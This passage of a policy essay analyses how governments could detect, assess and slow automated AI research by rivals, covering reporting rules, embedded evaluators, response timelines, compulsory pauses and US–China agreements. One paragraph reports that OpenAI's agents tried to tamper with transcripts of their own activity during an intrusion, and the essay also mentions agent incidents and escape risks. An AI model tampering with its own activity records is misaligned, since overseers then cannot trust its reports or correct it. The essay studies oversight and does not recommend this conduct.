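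They have a good point about the origin of the fear. In the decision rule, states are willing to act on weak evidence because a miss could do great harm, and that harm comes from what superintelligence might do. They also answer part of the critique by Wildeford and Delaney, who list seven features of nuclear deterrence and conclude that MAIM clearly lacks four and may lack the other three. One of the four is the ability to tell who attacked. MAIM doesn't need it, because sabotage can carry out the threat to stop a project even if nobody knows who did it.

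But the choice of trigger still affects how many mistakes states make. A government that has announced it will respond to full automation may feel obliged to act on evidence it would otherwise ignore, because backing down would weaken its later threats. A government that has announced nothing can more easily wait, but its rival may then cross a line without knowing it. Even if the fear comes from the race, states that respond to an early trigger with force would attack more harmless projects than states that begin by asking questions.

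## Ways to speed up the state or slow down the research

A government that doesn't want to attack on weak evidence can try to gain time by responding faster or by getting the research to slow down. Most published proposals address the government of the country where an AI company works, which can demand the company's records and order it to stop. A foreign government can do neither, so these proposals help it only if the home government shares what it learns or slows the project.

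### Reports, evaluators and inspections

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report standard indicators to them and to outside auditors.

| What a government wants to know | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| Could a loop run fast? | How far chips, data, training time and hard-to-automate tasks hold research back; how spending divides between people, experiments and AI researchers |
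| Has a loop started? | The share of research contributions that AI systems produce; the pace of gains in software efficiency |
| Are people still in control? | How the company decides to use new systems more widely; the role of AI in high-stakes research decisions; incidents |

The spending figures would be useful before any loop began, because researchers need them to estimate r. A government might then be able to judge whether to expect a climb of weeks or of years. According to Chan and colleagues, current reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators to report.

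The time saved depends on how often companies report. If each report covers a month and the company has two weeks to file it, news of full automation would take about a month on average to reach the government, and six weeks at worst. The middle estimate for detection was five weeks, so monthly reports would save only about a week. With weekly reports filed within two days, the news would arrive in nine days at most, saving almost four weeks.

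A company could also report important changes as they happen. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* recommends that developers quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research. It adds that governments could test the models companies use internally and interview or survey their technical staff.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with industry-wide figures to protect commercial secrets. Even if every company reports honestly, an industry average can hide rapid automation at a single company. Suppose AI systems lead 30 per cent of the research at each of five equally large companies, and one of them then automates all of its research. The average rises only to 44 per cent, which could be mistaken for ordinary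 growth.

The records behind a report may also be wrong. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity during the Hugging Face intrusion. A company that lets AI systems do its research may have to rely on those systems for an account of what they did.

Chan and colleagues suggest that independent experts test AI systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company to audit or supervise its research. They compare this with how American agencies supervise nuclear plants and national banks. An evaluator who worked alongside the researchers might notice within days that AI systems had taken over the research. However, the company might restrict what evaluators see, and evaluators might become reluctant to report people they work with every day. A foreign intelligence service could also try to recruit an evaluator,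 which would give companies a reason to restrict evaluators' access further.

Data-centre oversight could shorten the last stage of a state's response as well as the first. Chan and colleagues propose that governments, operators and AI companies prepare ways to pause particular research workloads. A home government with such an arrangement might stop an automated research loop within hours. Foreign inspectors would find this harder because they would need records of what the chips had run, and those records would also be valuable to thieves.

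Some safety measures would make foreign states slower to detect automated research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* recommends security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a developer's software, and Chan and colleagues suggest running some automated research on isolated networks. These measures would make theft and escape less likely, but they would also shut out a rival's spies. A rival that could no longer observe the research might be more willing to act on a guess.

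### Faster assessment

Analysts would lose less time if they had agreed beforehand on what counts as automation. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, for example, AI agents automate "most" of a company's research and engineering when giving them up would reduce the company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. An analyst could ask the company's managers to make that comparison, but the managers would be guessing about something they had never tried. The paper describes its thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", and this one falls well short of full automation.

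Analysts could practise on public data. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* compares changes in human review with signs of AI use in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026. Open projects may differ greatly from work inside a frontier company, but practising on them would at least teach analysts which indicators are easy to misread.

A standing team of experts could save more time than a definition. American agencies took 60 days to check Israel's evidence on al-Kibar, but the "fast track" for an intelligence estimate takes two to three weeks. A team that already followed the main AI companies might meet that schedule and save about six weeks. Generous and colleagues want the American nuclear laboratories to have an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a computing centre where the laboratories could run AI agents at scale and see what a rival might discover.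 In 2025 they wrote that the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defence needs, mainly because it lacked computing infrastructure and its procurement was slow.

President Trump has since created a central body for AI policy, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the body, and its other members include the vice-president and the treasury secretary. With an intelligence chief in charge, warnings about foreign AI might reach decision-makers faster. But according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), Trump gave the body the task of coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead, which is different from watching for a loop.

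AI systems could help analysts by translating text, sorting stolen files and drafting assessments. They could also spread a mistake faster than people would. If several agencies used the same model, they might all misread a document in the same way, and their agreement would look like confirmation. American agencies made that kind of error over Iraq without AI. A rival that knew which model the agencies used could plant documents designed to mislead it. Analysts would probably also be working with older AI tools than the systems they were trying to assess.

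### Decisions made in advance

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments draw up emergency plans and run war games before an intelligence explosion starts. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* adds that governments may need new legal powers to intervene quickly.

The historical cases suggest that a public commitment made in advance might save time. Kennedy had made one and decided 19 days faster than Bush, who had not, though Kennedy also faced a more urgent threat.

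A prepared response can make a false alarm much more dangerous. In the earlier example of monthly checks with a 2 per cent error rate, a harmless rival had a 22 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year. If an alarm triggered an automatic attack, the state would have the same chance of starting a conflict by mistake. Generous and colleagues warn that AI-assisted covert action could turn a minor crisis into a major war without the usual steps of escalation. A safer plan would automate only the early steps, such as alerting leaders and sending more spies, and require a new decision before any use of force.

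Chan and colleagues point out that badly designed emergency powers also carry a domestic risk, because a government could use them to slow every company except its favourite.

Direct channels between governments could save time by letting one side ask the other what is happening. A convincing answer might end a false alarm in a day, when analysts would have needed weeks. But a government that was running a secret loop would have a strong reason to lie or stall, as Olmert feared Syria would. A channel is therefore better suited to accidents, which both governments want to stop, than to a bid for dominance.

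### Whether AI would speed up governments as much as laboratories

The following table combines these savings. It assumes that a foreign government could see a company's weekly reports, which no current arrangement allows.

| Stage | Middle estimate | With preparation | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 5 weeks | 9 days | Permission to spy or inspect |
| Assess | 60 days | 3 weeks | Agreement between agencies |
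| Decide | 25 days | 6 days | Consent of leaders, cabinets and allies |
| Act | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | Orders and readiness to face retaliation |
| Total | About 6 months | About 3 months | |

With a slow start and an exponent of 0.39, a three-month response would let a state wait until the rival's software was 36 times as good as at full automation, instead of 9 times. With a fast start and no acceleration, the state could wait until about three weeks after full automation, later than it could before. If the fast loop also accelerated, the climb would take 1.3 months, so a three-month response would still be too late.

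AI could speed up governments as well as laboratories, but probably not by as much. Even if AI systems could detect and assess a loop instantly, the middle estimate would still leave 81 days to decide and act, so the whole response would be only a little more than twice as fast. If leaders had also agreed on their response in advance, 62 days would remain, nearly all of them spent on action. In Forethought's median case, full automation makes software progress eight times as fast. To match that speedup, a government would have to complete all four stages in 22 days, less time than Bush took over his decision alone.

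A company can take people out of its research because it needs only the results, while a government usually needs consent as well. Better analysis would not have shortened the Israeli cabinet's five-week debate, because the ministers already agreed that the building was a reactor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* says that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI, and that rapid progress could push officials into hasty or unenforceable restrictions. It also says that rapid progress might spur reform and that AI forecasting might help institutions adapt.

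Governments could act faster by letting AI systems make decisions, but the American and Chinese leaders have reportedly ruled this out for major military operations. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no such operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) In a more general account by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

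Human involvement can also become a formality. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations, whatever they are. A general who approved an attack after reading a one-page AI summary would satisfy the agreement as Bessent described it.

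### Slowing the research

The alternative is to give governments more time. Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to pace automated research, including safety requirements that companies must meet before continuing and limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. The growth law gives a rough estimate of how much time such rules could add. As before, growth ends when software is 1,000 times as good as it was at full automation.

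A compulsory pause adds the same delay however fast the loop runs. If a company had to stop all research for three months after every tenfold improvement, it would stop twice during the climb, at 10 times and at 100 times, adding six months. Even the fastest loop in the earlier examples would then take 7.3 months instead of 1.3, just long enough for a six-month response. A limit of one tenfold improvement in any six months would slow this loop more, because the climb would then take at least a year.

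The pause works this well only if the research itself stops. If AI researchers kept developing new methods while the company waited to use them, progress would jump when the pause ended. The pause would then act more like the three-month delay in Li and colleagues' equation, which stretched the fastest climb to about ten months in the earlier calculation while the researchers kept working.

Limits on computing power have a less certain effect. With Forethought's exponent of 0.3, cutting the number of AI researchers to a tenth would only halve the pace of research, though the effect would be larger if the company also lost chips for experiments. A fixed limit would also weaken over time, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. To keep the workforce constant, regulators would have to halve the permitted computing power every time software efficiency doubled. After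 six doublings, the company could use only a sixty-fourth of its original allowance. In the earlier example, holding research effort constant stretched the first six doublings from 39 days to about three years, but it is hard to imagine a company or its government accepting such a strict limit.

A cap on unsupervised automation would require people to keep doing part of the research. At today's pace, a thousandfold improvement in software would take about 45 months. For it to take at least six months, research could run no more than 7.5 times as fast as now, so people would have to do at least 13 per cent of the work at their present speed. If a rule reserved only 10 per cent for people, the same improvement could happen in 4.5 months. Such a quota would be easy to meet on paper, as would a trigger based on human approvals.

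All these rules are hard for a foreign government to check. If a company shut down a whole data centre, its electricity use would fall sharply, but if it stopped only its research, it could let customers use the chips and its electricity use would stay about the same. Companies also fall behind their competitors if they slow down alone, which is why Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare tools for verifying agreements on the pace of AI progress. They also want more funding for verification research.

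One country can try to slow another without its consent. In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in other countries, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. This may delay a Chinese loop, but it could also make one harder to detect, because a company that uses Chinese chips at home instead of renting chips abroad leaves no records with a foreign operator. Slowing only the follower also widens the leader's advantage, and in Delaney's analysis a wide gap gives the follower a reason to attack.

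### What existed by December 2026

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover, or what each side would have to disclose.

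The US and China may still lack much of what they need to run an AI incident channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need a threshold for telling each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel. He thinks a likely case for notification is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A company that quietly automated its research would not cause either kind of incident, so the channel might not cover it.

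The US-China dialogue might eventually help with assessment. Before the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would make it easier to agree on what a model can do, but an automated research loop could run for months on unreleased models. After the meeting, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI without saying what they would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

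In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The published commitments don't mention how much research AI systems do. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such voluntary commitments can come to shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

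In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Both companies also interrupted their own work in 2026. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another incident with an agent, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. These pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks when it wants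 to, but they were responses to security problems, and each company decided for itself when to stop and restart.

| Arrangement | What it tells a foreign government about automated research |
|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Nothing, unless the research causes an incident that the other side chooses to report |
| US–China dialogue | Possibly how the other side tests models |
| White House accord | Nothing directly, since auditors work for the companies |
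| Embedded evaluators | Only what the evaluators or companies publish |
| Companies' training pauses | That a company says it has stopped, with no way to check |
| Companies' published automation figures | The share of research that AI systems lead, by the company's own count |

Only the published figures measure automation itself, and no agreement requires anyone to publish them. The companies that publish them are American, so China learns more about American research from these figures than the United States learns about Chinese research.
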